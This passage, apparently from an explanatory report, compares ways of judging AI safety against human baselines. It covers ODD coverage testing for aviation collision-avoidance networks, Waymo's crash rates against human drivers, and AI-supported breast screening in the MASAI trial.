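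Both measures apply to one parameter at a time. A test set can have the right share of landings with low sun and the right share with wet runways, yet contain no landing with both.

### Dividing the ODD into cells

To check combinations, EASA suggests dividing the ODD into cells and counting the data points in each. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, did this for the vertical network, using data from the earlier simulations. They divided the difference in height into 100 ranges of 30 feet, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32 ranges, and the time to closest approach into 60 one-second steps. The previous advisory has nine possible values, so the number of cells is

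100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000

The researchers first left out the previous advisory and the other aircraft's vertical speed, which was fixed in their simulations. That reduced the number of cells to 192,000. They then removed cells in which they considered a conflict impossible or unlikely. For example, an aircraft climbing or descending at the maximum of 3,200 feet a minute can close a vertical gap of 533 feet in ten seconds. Ten seconds before closest approach, it can therefore come within 100 feet of the other aircraft's height only if the gap is 633 feet or less. The researchers also removed cells in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically, which left 76,416.

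The data covered only 2,001 of these cells, or 2.6%, although it reached 90% of the height bins and every time bin when each parameter was considered alone. The low figure is unsurprising, because nobody had designed the simulations to cover the ODD. The list of empty cells is useful because the researchers can turn it into new simulations.

Stefani and colleagues maintain that their reduction discards no combination relevant to safety. That is true only if the network gives sensible advice in the cells they removed. For example, two aircraft that are moving apart are in danger if the network tells one to head back towards the other's altitude. In the stress tests of ACAS Xa, Lee and colleagues found an encounter that would have ended safely without the system's advice. Leaving out the previous advisory is also risky, because some of the failures they found involved a reversal of earlier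 advice.

A cell also counts as covered once it contains one data point, whatever the network did there. According to the paper, this shows only that someone tested the region. One correct piece of advice is consistent with the network being wrong in up to 95% of the situations in that cell. Limiting the error rate to 1% would take about 300 randomly chosen situations per cell, or 23 million in all. A simulator could run that many for three parameters, but not enough for a long list of them.

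### Pairs instead of full combinations

Ten parameters with five ranges each have 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. LM-16 requires coverage only of all *pairs* of parameters, which is usually taken to mean that every range of one parameter must appear at least once with every range of every other. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of ranges, for a total of 1,125. Each test covers 45 of these, so at least 25 tests are necessary, and 50 well-chosen ones are enough.

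The saving comes at a price, which is easiest to see with three parameters and two ranges each. These four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Sun | Runway surface | Markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Wet | Fresh |
| 2 | Low | Dry | Worn |
| 3 | High | Wet | Worn |
| 4 | High | Dry | Fresh |

A detector might recognize fresh markings despite glare from a wet runway, and worn markings when there is no glare, and fail only when low sun, a wet surface and worn markings coincide. It would pass all four tests, and the applicant could truthfully report 100% pairwise coverage.

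The gap is larger with ten parameters, which form 120 groups of three. Each group has 125 combinations of ranges, making 15,000 in total. Each test covers 120 of these, so 50 tests can cover at most 6,000. If a failure depends on one particular combination of three ranges, and all 15,000 are equally likely to cause it, the tests have at least a 60% chance of missing it. If the ranges were equally common and independent, that combination would occur in one approach in 125, which is far too often for a landing system to fail.

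Covering every three-way combination would take at least 125 tests, which is still practical in simulation, and covering every four-way combination would take at least 625. Pairwise coverage is therefore best as a minimum, with extra tests for combinations that engineers have a physical reason to expect will cause problems, such as glare with faint markings.

Neither DLR study reports a figure for pairwise coverage. Before the researchers removed any cells, the three remaining parameters in the vertical network's ODD had 11,120 pairs of ranges. Covering every pair would take at least 6,000 tests, compared with 192,000 for every combination of all three.

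### Parameters nobody listed

All these measures count only the conditions that someone has listed. The vertical network's five inputs include the difference in height between the aircraft but not their height above the ground. In the 2025 collision near Washington, TCAS gave no resolution advisory because the jet was below 900 feet. A tester could fill all 55 million cells without testing that limit. The ODD also does not include a third aircraft, and the coordination failures that stress testing found in ACAS X occurred only when one was present.

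Images are harder still because, as EASA notes, nobody can list every background a camera might see. One method it suggests is a program that compares whole data sets and accepts only those that resemble real use. This doesn't require labels or a list of parameters, but someone still has to collect examples from real use and choose the data sets that the program should reject.

EASA's other safeguards include an expert review of the ODD (DA-07), a second look at it after testing (DM-08), and monitoring for unfamiliar inputs in service. These help, but experts can all miss the same thing, and the monitors that Dario and colleagues tried on runway images missed most of the errors caused by one kind of blur.

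A two-year EU-funded research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), looked for practical ways to meet the objectives. According to EASA, a consortium of Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried it out. Its main finding on completeness, as the concept paper reports it, is that applicants must assess each case separately, with several methods and usually with extensive expert work and judgement. The methods it identified include:

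- *Principal component analysis*, which compresses the data into two or three dimensions so that people can look for clusters and holes in a plot.
- *Entropy-based analysis*, which looks for regions of the data so complex that they probably need more examples.
- *Sample-wise similarity analysis*, which compares one data set with another, such as the test set with the training set.

All of these still require judgement. A rare condition contributes little to the overall variation, so its absence may not show in a plot. A close match between training and test sets doesn't help if both lack the same condition.

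Another approach is to derive the ODD from recorded operations. Experts can usually give the range of each parameter, but they struggle to describe how parameters depend on one another, especially when weather is involved. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026), DLR researchers place a smooth bump around each recorded operating condition. The height of bump i at a new condition x is

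αᵢ(x) = exp(−dᵢ²/2)

where dᵢ is the distance from the recorded condition, measured in widths of the bump. The combined score is

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − α_N)

A condition one width away from each of two recorded conditions gets 0.61 from each bump, for a combined score of 0.85. At three widths from both, the score is 0.02. A condition is inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The researchers set this threshold using further recorded conditions and a limit on how many of these it may wrongly exclude. If a condition known to be outside the ODD scores too high, the method narrows the bumps that contribute most to its score until the score is low enough.

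Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial benchmarks and one real aviation case. The method can capture undocumented dependencies, but only between recorded parameters. Using the same flights to define the ODD and to show that the test data cover it would also be circular. A better check is to collect new flights and count how many fall outside the ODD. If 3,000 independent flights all fall inside, the rule of three supports a claim that at most 0.1% of such flights would fall outside, judging only by the recorded parameters.

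### Human performance and the FAA's approach

The performance a system needs depends on the safety assessment of the aircraft or service it belongs to, and the applicant has to use the test results in that assessment. This requirement is closer to an absolute failure rate than to an expert baseline, and an applicant cannot meet any of the objectives above by showing that a system performs as well as a pilot. At the September conference, EASA added that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations", which makes aviation's present safety record a kind of incumbent baseline.

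A comparison with pilots can still be useful evidence, but a runway detector that misses as many runways as a pilot may be good enough to assist a pilot but not to replace one.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out broad principles rather than numbered objectives for data. The agency plans to start with lower-risk uses and gain experience before moving on. The roadmap distinguishes systems whose training ends before they enter service from those that keep learning, which EASA's Issue 02 rules out for now. Its principles don't include matching human performance, and one is to avoid treating AI as if it were a person. The American research is also unfinished. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify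 such systems with confidence.

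## Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Cars crash far more often than airliners, so a driverless fleet can build up a crash record large enough to compare with that of human drivers. Waymo has the best record so far. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. A crash rate per mile also includes the miles driven without a crash, which aviation accident records leave out.

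Driverless cars are usually compared with everyone who drives in the same cities, including drunk, tired and distracted drivers. This is closer to an incumbent baseline than an expert one, because it covers the driving that Waymo's cars would replace.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's researchers have published several peer-reviewed comparisons. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles*, found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers would have had. The latest peer-reviewed paper the company cites, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

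Waymo publishes newer figures on its website using the same methods, though nobody has peer-reviewed these updates separately. The figures include every crash in which a Waymo car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
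| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals in the table are calculated from Waymo's crash counts, with the human rates treated as exact because they are based on billions of miles. The last row has the widest interval because it is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

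### Building the human baseline

Waymo's researchers calculate human crash rates from police crash reports and official estimates of miles driven. They include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo's taxis use, so they leave out freeways.

They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. If two cars from a driverless fleet each hit somebody else's car, the fleet has two crashed vehicles, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make the fleet look almost 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

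The human baseline also has to be adjusted for location, because crashes are more common in dense areas. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in its suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average across the city is 2.8. If the taxis do 60% of their driving in the centre, the human rate for the same mix of driving is 4.4. Waymo makes this adjustment using small map areas. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't yet adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

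The last correction is for crashes that people never report. Waymo uses a federal estimate that police don't hear about 32% of injury crashes. If they record 100, those are 68% of the total, and the total is

100 / 0.68 = 147

The correction therefore raises the human rate in Waymo's comparison by 47%, from 2.56 injury crashes per million miles in police records to 3.77. The Waymo cars' rate of 0.67 is 74% lower than the uncorrected human rate and 82% lower than the corrected one.

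The national estimate may be wrong for a particular city, as Waymo acknowledges, but most of the reduction remains without that estimate. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes. If people fail to report some of those crashes too, its figures understate the difference.

Insurance claims provide a second baseline that doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims, which are made by other people who hold the insured car responsible. According to Waymo, the study covered more than 25 million miles and found that its cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so better vehicles explain little of the difference.

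### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study used crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. Until 2025, these included contacts as slight as a car scraping its underside on a driveway. The researchers read the reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. About 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged met that standard.

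IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% below the human rate. The 95% interval for that reduction, which accounts only for chance variation, is roughly 60% to 76%.

This interval doesn't include the uncertainty from the judgement about reporting. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) applied a similar written test to the same kind of reports and classed 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, the reduction would be 61%. The conclusion that Waymo's cars crash less often still holds, but the exact percentage depends on what counts as a crash.

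San Francisco shows how much the human baseline matters. IIHS found that Waymo had 35% fewer crashes than human drivers there, the smallest reduction in any city it studied except Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles and had a crash rate 4% higher than the human rate. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, its largest reduction in any city. The two counts cover different years and outcomes, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the low IIHS figure. Waymo's injury crash rate varies fairly little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human baseline it uses ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. Differences between cities in percentage reduction therefore mostly reflect differences in the human baseline.

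None of this shows that driverless cars in general are safer. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo. An earlier study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), compared Waymo and Cruise with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the human drivers over about a million miles, and Cruise had a significantly higher one.

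### Which crashes became rarer

Waymo's reductions differ greatly by type of crash. The table gives injury crashes over the whole 271.3 million miles.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
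| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, probably because the car behind usually has a human driver. Jang found that, in the more serious rear-end crashes of all the driverless operators, the driverless car hit the vehicle ahead 0.12 times for each time another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers the ratio is 1, since every such crash has one striking and one struck vehicle.

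Applying Jang's ratio to Waymo's 88 crashes suggests that its cars hit another vehicle in about 9 and were hit in about 79. Human drivers would have had about 85 of each. On this rough estimate, Waymo's cars ran into others far less often than human drivers would have, but were hit from behind nearly as often. The estimate also gives no sign that cautious or abrupt braking by driverless cars causes many extra collisions, which is a common worry.

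Jang's other main results compare the mix of crashes, which doesn't require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path each made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The result for turning crashes is less certain because Jang used a language model to classify the written reports, and the federal data contain no field for checking how well it identified these turns.

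Driverless cars' injury figures are also lower partly because the cars are often empty. About half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data happened with no passenger on board, while a human-driven car always contains at least one person who can be hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often a fairly serious crash injures someone. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. This is a good answer for the injury total, but it doesn't show how safe a passenger is in the crashes that still happen.

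### An attentive driver as the standard

Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, raises the most common objection, that an average which includes impaired and distracted drivers is a low bar. Suppose, as an invented example, that such drivers do 10% of the mileage and have half the injury crashes. Everyone else's crash rate is then 0.56 times the average, and Waymo's 82% reduction becomes 68% when compared with these other drivers. Calculating the real shares would require knowing how many miles impaired people drive. Waymo says the average is the right baseline for estimating how its cars affect current road safety.

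However, Waymo rejected the average human driver as the benchmark for deciding whether its software is ready. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) argued that beating drivers at their worst was too easy a test and proposed a "nominal safe driver" instead. Waymo developed that idea into NIEON, a computer model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict.

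*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains how the model sets a pass mark. Engineers simulate situations in which another road user creates the danger, first with Waymo's software responding and then with NIEON. They compare the number of collisions and the number likely to cause injury. The difficulty of the test depends on how quickly NIEON responds, which researchers estimated from real drivers who were looking at the road:

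response time = a + b × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is how long the danger takes to become clear, and the constants a and b come from fitting a line to the data. With invented values of a = 0.4 seconds and b = 0.7, NIEON would respond after 0.75 seconds to a car that brakes hard and becomes an obvious danger in half a second. If a car drifted across and took two seconds to become an obvious danger, NIEON would respond after 1.8 seconds.

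Waymo can make the standard stricter by reducing a. It uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users than for conflicts with vehicles. At 30 miles an hour, cutting a by 0.2 seconds makes the model start braking 2.7 metres sooner, so the software has to avoid more collisions to match it. The pass mark therefore depends partly on Waymo's own decision about how much risk is acceptable.

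Waymo also ran its software through reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. Avoiding a crash in the first role may require little more than keeping to the speed limit and stopping at red lights. The 82% is harder to interpret because a real driver failed to avoid every one of these crashes. A sober driver watching the road would have avoided some of them too. Only NIEON's result on the same crashes can show whether the software did better than such a driver, and Waymo's safety page doesn't include that result.

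### The "competent and careful" driver

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on highways and do all the driving while they are engaged. Such a system must avoid collisions at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. An annex includes two computer models of this driver as guidance on which crashes such a driver could have prevented.

The first model handles a *cut-in*, in which a slower car moves across from the next lane, as follows:

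1. It ignores the other car until that car is more than 37.5 centimetres from the centre of its own lane.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. It brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away at the current speeds. Its deceleration reaches 7.6 metres per second squared, which is hard braking, after 0.6 seconds.

Suppose a car travelling at 54 km/h cuts in front of one travelling at 90 km/h, so that the gap closes at 10 metres a second. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres in the 1.15 seconds before the model brakes, and by another 9.5 metres before the two speeds match. The model therefore avoids a collision if the gap was more than about 21 metres when the other car left the middle of its lane. If an automated system crashes in this situation, the crash counts as preventable if the gap was 25 metres, but not if it was 15 metres.

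Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, checked the benchmark models against real drivers. They took 38 near-crashes in which another vehicle cut in and the driver braked in time, from a study that had recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers. They removed the driver's braking from each recording and let each model respond instead. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

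The first model braked later than the real driver in 27 of the 34 cases where it braked, by a median of half a second, and it crashed in three. In the example above, a driver who braked just as hard but half a second sooner would need a gap of only 16 metres to avoid a collision. A system that matched the model could therefore be excused for a crash at any gap between 16 and 21 metres that this driver would have avoided.

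The real drivers all avoided crashing, but the researchers studied only near-crashes, so this isn't evidence of skill. Their timing is better evidence. Two thirds of these drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was closer to average or below average than to "competent and careful". They attribute the model's delay partly to its reaction time, which is the same however fast the other car moves across. NIEON's response time at least depends on how quickly the danger develops.

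The regulation's second model estimates risk continuously and brakes gently at first. It never crashed. It braked before the real driver in 28 of the 38 cases, and its median lead across all 38 was 0.7 seconds. In one case it braked for a car two lanes away. A model this cautious can set an impossible standard. It may avoid a crash that no person could avoid, because it had already slowed down for a slight drift that any sensible driver would ignore.

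Regulators are now extending the idea to other automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to use the competent and careful driver as a general comparator. Manufacturers would choose how to apply it and explain their choice. This avoids writing a faulty model into law, but it also allows a company to choose an undemanding one.

### Deaths are still too rare

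Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The US death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. This would take 12.5 years for 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night. The 275 million miles follows from the rule of three, which can also be used with Waymo's rates for human drivers to calculate the mileage needed for less severe outcomes.

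| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles, almost the last figure, but with at least one death. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. With one death, the mileage needed rises to about 435 million. At the national rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles, but there would be one or none about a fifth of the time by chance.

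The national death rate isn't quite the right standard either. It includes freeways and rural roads, and it counts only deaths, while Waymo's record counts any crash involving its cars. Waymo agrees that it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately. Its cars have been in about three crashes with serious injury or death, against 58 expected of human drivers. That makes its death rate unlikely to be higher than theirs, but it doesn't measure the rate. Estimating a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, which means 8.8 billion miles at the human rate and even more for a safer fleet.

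### What a better average can hide

Waymo's total mileage combines many versions of its software, so a dangerous update could go unnoticed for a while among hundreds of millions of earlier miles. Waymo answers that it tests each version before release and that recent miles make up a growing share of the total. About a quarter of its Phoenix miles date from the first half of 2026.

Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, so if an update raised its injury crashes to the human rate, the increase would soon show up in crash data. Over ten million miles, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes and Waymo's cars 7. Human drivers would have only about two crashes with serious injury or death over the same distance, which is too few to judge an update. Evidence about these severe crashes still has to come from simulation and the company's other tests before release.

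Waymo also chooses where its cars operate. Reweighting accounts for the neighbourhoods it serves, but the result doesn't extend to freeways or to snow, which none of its cities gets much of. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service to fix how its cars handle construction sites. Federal data showed no Waymo crashes in Phoenix connected with freeway construction, so counting crashes would not have revealed the problem beforehand.

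A fault that no human driver has could cause many crashes and still leave Waymo's average better than that of human drivers. Waymo's cars could have had another 500 injury crashes from such a fault and still had a third fewer than the human total. The breakdown by crash type offers some protection, since Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers in every category listed. But those categories come from human crash data, and an unfamiliar kind of failure may not stand out in any of them.

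The transport journalist Andrew Hawkins reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. A car that blocks an intersection or delays an ambulance may do serious harm without hitting anything. Waymo's crash count includes collisions with its stopped cars, but not harm to a patient whose ambulance is delayed.

IIHS thinks the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage. If a company stopped publishing its mileage, regulators couldn't tell whether a rise in its crashes meant that its cars had become more dangerous or had driven further.

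## AI in breast screening compared with radiologists

In breast screening, researchers can allocate women at random, whereas those comparing Waymo with human taxi drivers have to adjust for where each drives because passengers aren't randomly assigned. Breast screening researchers first compared AI with radiologists on test sets, then ran a trial with more than 100,000 women in Sweden.

Screening programmes invite all women in certain age groups to have a mammogram, an X-ray of each breast, usually from two angles. A radiologist either clears the woman until the next round or recalls her for more tests. Most of the women have no symptoms, and earlier rounds have already caught many cancers, so radiologists find cancer in only about 5 to 7 women in 1,000 in a typical round.

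European guidelines recommend *double reading*, in which two radiologists read every mammogram and can refer doubtful cases to a consensus meeting. Double reading is both the expert baseline and the incumbent baseline for AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading…* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that it finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. For 100,000 women, that means 100,000 extra readings to find about 44 more cancers, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Some cancers still get through. A cancer diagnosed between a clear mammogram and the next screening is called an *interval cancer*.

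### Why test sets contain extra cancers

A radiologist's *sensitivity* is the share of women with cancer she recalls, and her *specificity* is the share of women without cancer she clears. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, a test set of 1,000 ordinary mammograms contains six cancers. If a radiologist spots five of them, her measured sensitivity is 83%, with a 95% interval from 36% to nearly 100%. A set with 100 cancers would need about 16,700 mammograms, which would take her more than 300 hours to read at 50 an hour.

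Researchers therefore use *enriched* test sets, with extra cancers added. Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008), in *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, gave 28 readers 200 mammograms, 30 of them from women with cancer. Software can read much larger sets. Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, used an enriched sample with 1,254 cancers. A sample without added cancers would need about 209,000 women to include that many, at a rate of 6 per 1,000.

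Enrichment changes what a recall means. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of recalled women who have cancer:

PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of all the women who have cancer. Suppose a reader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%:

| Per 1,000 women | Screening (6 cancers) | Enriched set (500 cancers) |
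|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer recalled | 5.4 | 450 |
| Women without cancer recalled | 49.7 | 25 |
| Positive predictive value | 9.8% | 94.7% |

The same reader's recalls are correct one time in ten in screening and 19 times in 20 on the enriched set. The tester can easily correct for this difference by recalculating with the real prevalence, but only if the added cases are as hard as those in screening and the reader treats them the same way.

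### Reading in the laboratory and in the clinic

Good evidence shows that radiologists read test sets differently from clinical cases, but studies disagree about whether they perform better or worse on them. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance…*, describe an experiment in which Evans and colleagues added 100 cancer cases to ordinary clinical work, slowly enough to keep the prevalence at 1%. Six radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in clinical work, but 12% when the same cases appeared in a test set where half the cases were cancers. People may look less carefully for something they rarely find, or need stronger evidence to report it, though the two settings also differed in other ways.

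By contrast, *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) found that nine experienced radiologists did significantly better on average in the clinic than when they reread mammograms from their own clinical work, mixed with others, in an enriched set. Their clinical results also varied less from one radiologist to another. However, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) report in *Screening Mammography* that the radiologists had help from detection software in the clinic.

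Soh and colleagues tried to remove such differences by having ten expert readers each reread 200 of their own cases. Their decisions agreed reasonably well with the original ones, with a Kendall's W of 0.72 to 0.73 when they could see the woman's previous mammograms and 0.69 when they could not. Other experts who read one set twice in identical conditions had a W of 0.77. The ten readers' sensitivity seemed higher on the test sets, though not significantly. Some of that rise may come from how the researchers chose the cases. They aimed to include ten cancers that each reader had originally caught and ten that the reader had missed, so the original sensitivity was artificially close to 50% and would tend to move back towards the reader's usual level on a second reading.

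A test set could still show which radiologists read better, even if their scores on it differ from their performance in the clinic. Miglioretti and colleagues checked this with 83 American radiologists, who read sets of about 110 mammograms with either 15 or 30 cancers. Across all the sets, the correlation between a radiologist's rank on the test and in the clinic was about 0.15 for both sensitivity and specificity. On the sets with fewer and subtler cancers, the correlation for sensitivity reached 0.46.

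Sampling error must be part of the reason the correlations are low. The radiologists had seen an average of only 26 cancers each in three years of clinical work, enough to measure a sensitivity of 87% to within about 13 points either way. Even so, a tester who picks the radiologists who score best on an enriched set can't assume they are the best in practice.

If radiologists do worse in a laboratory than in routine screening, laboratory studies make AI look better against them than it would in practice, because software gives the same score to the same image wherever it runs. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports results that fit this. It uses the *AUC*, the chance that a reader rates a random mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a random one without. In laboratory reader studies, AI had an AUC of 0.87 and radiologists 0.81.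 When researchers compared AI with radiologists' original decisions on consecutive women in screening, the two performed similarly.

### What happened to computer-aided detection

An older technology, *computer-aided detection* (CAD), had already shown that tools that help radiologists in reader studies may not help them in practice. CAD marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. It did well in reader studies, and clinics adopted it.

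According to Lång and colleagues, a study by Fenton and colleagues found that detection of *in situ* cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so, rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms after clinics introduced computer-aided detection (CAD). The rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and detection of invasive cancers didn't rise. CAD also increased false positives and costs, and researchers eventually concluded that its benefits did not justify using it in screening.

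One explanation is prevalence. In a hypothetical example, CAD marks 90% of mammograms with cancer and 20% of those without. On a test set with equal numbers of each, 82% of the marked mammograms show cancer, so the marks deserve attention. In screening, where cancer is much rarer, only one marked mammogram in 38 does. Radiologists who take every mark seriously will recall many more healthy women, but if they learn to dismiss the marks, they will also dismiss some correct ones.

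### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested newer software in ordinary screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden. Of the first 80,160 women to attend, 127 opted out.

The clinic's image system assigned each woman to a group after the radiographer had taken her mammogram, so the allocation could not affect the images. In the control group, radiologists used standard double reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also marked suspicious areas, but only on mammograms that scored 8 or more, because the researchers worried that too many marks would cause false positives. Radiologists looked at each image without the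 marks before turning them on.

The radiologists knew which group they were reading and rolled a die before each session to choose it. The researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women, when they could halt the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 per 1,000. The rate was 6.1 per 1,000, and they continued the trial.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer…* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity…* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancer results after two years of follow-up.

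| | Radiologists with AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Invasive | 270 | 217 |
| In situ | 68 | 45 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers per woman screened than radiologists without it (95% interval 9% to 51%), and did 44% fewer readings. The false-positive rate was almost the same in both groups.

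The AI worked largely by sorting the mammograms. At the safety check, 7% of the AI group's mammograms had a score of 10, and these contained 208 of the group's 244 screen-detected cancers. So radiologists read one list with a cancer in every 14 mammograms and another with a cancer in about every 1,000. Lång and colleagues deliberately used the effect of prevalence on readers. They expected that knowing the risk would make radiologists more alert on the first list and less inclined to recall healthy women on the second.

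### Cancers that appeared between screenings

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Diagnosing one of these is called *overdiagnosis*, and it can lead to unnecessary treatment, so finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit. The number of interval cancers is a better measure, because these cancers tend to be more dangerous and a screening method that catches important cancers earlier should leave fewer of them.

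The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading was *non-inferior* to double reading, meaning not worse by more than a set margin. The researchers would accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for the lighter workload. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported reading was therefore narrowly within the margin, but the result doesn't establish that it reduces interval cancers.

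The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but more than two thirds of it came from finding extra cancers at screening. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, which gives a sensitivity of 338/420 with AI and 262/355 without. If AI had prevented no interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338/431, or 78.4%. Finding overdiagnosed cancers would raise sensitivity just as much as finding dangerous ones.

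Random allocation should have put about equal numbers of women with cancer in each group, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group, counting interval cancers. Chance may explain some of the difference. The rest must be cancers that AI helped to find at least one screening round early, or overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and that the lowest grade of in situ cancer, the kind most likely to be harmless, did not increase. These findings are somewhat reassuring. Later screening rounds should give a clearer answer, because the control group's total should catch up if AI found the extra cancers early.

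### Radiologists with AI, not AI alone

The MASAI trial compared two ways of organising radiologists' work. A radiologist read every mammogram and made the final decision, so the trial doesn't show how well the software would perform by itself.

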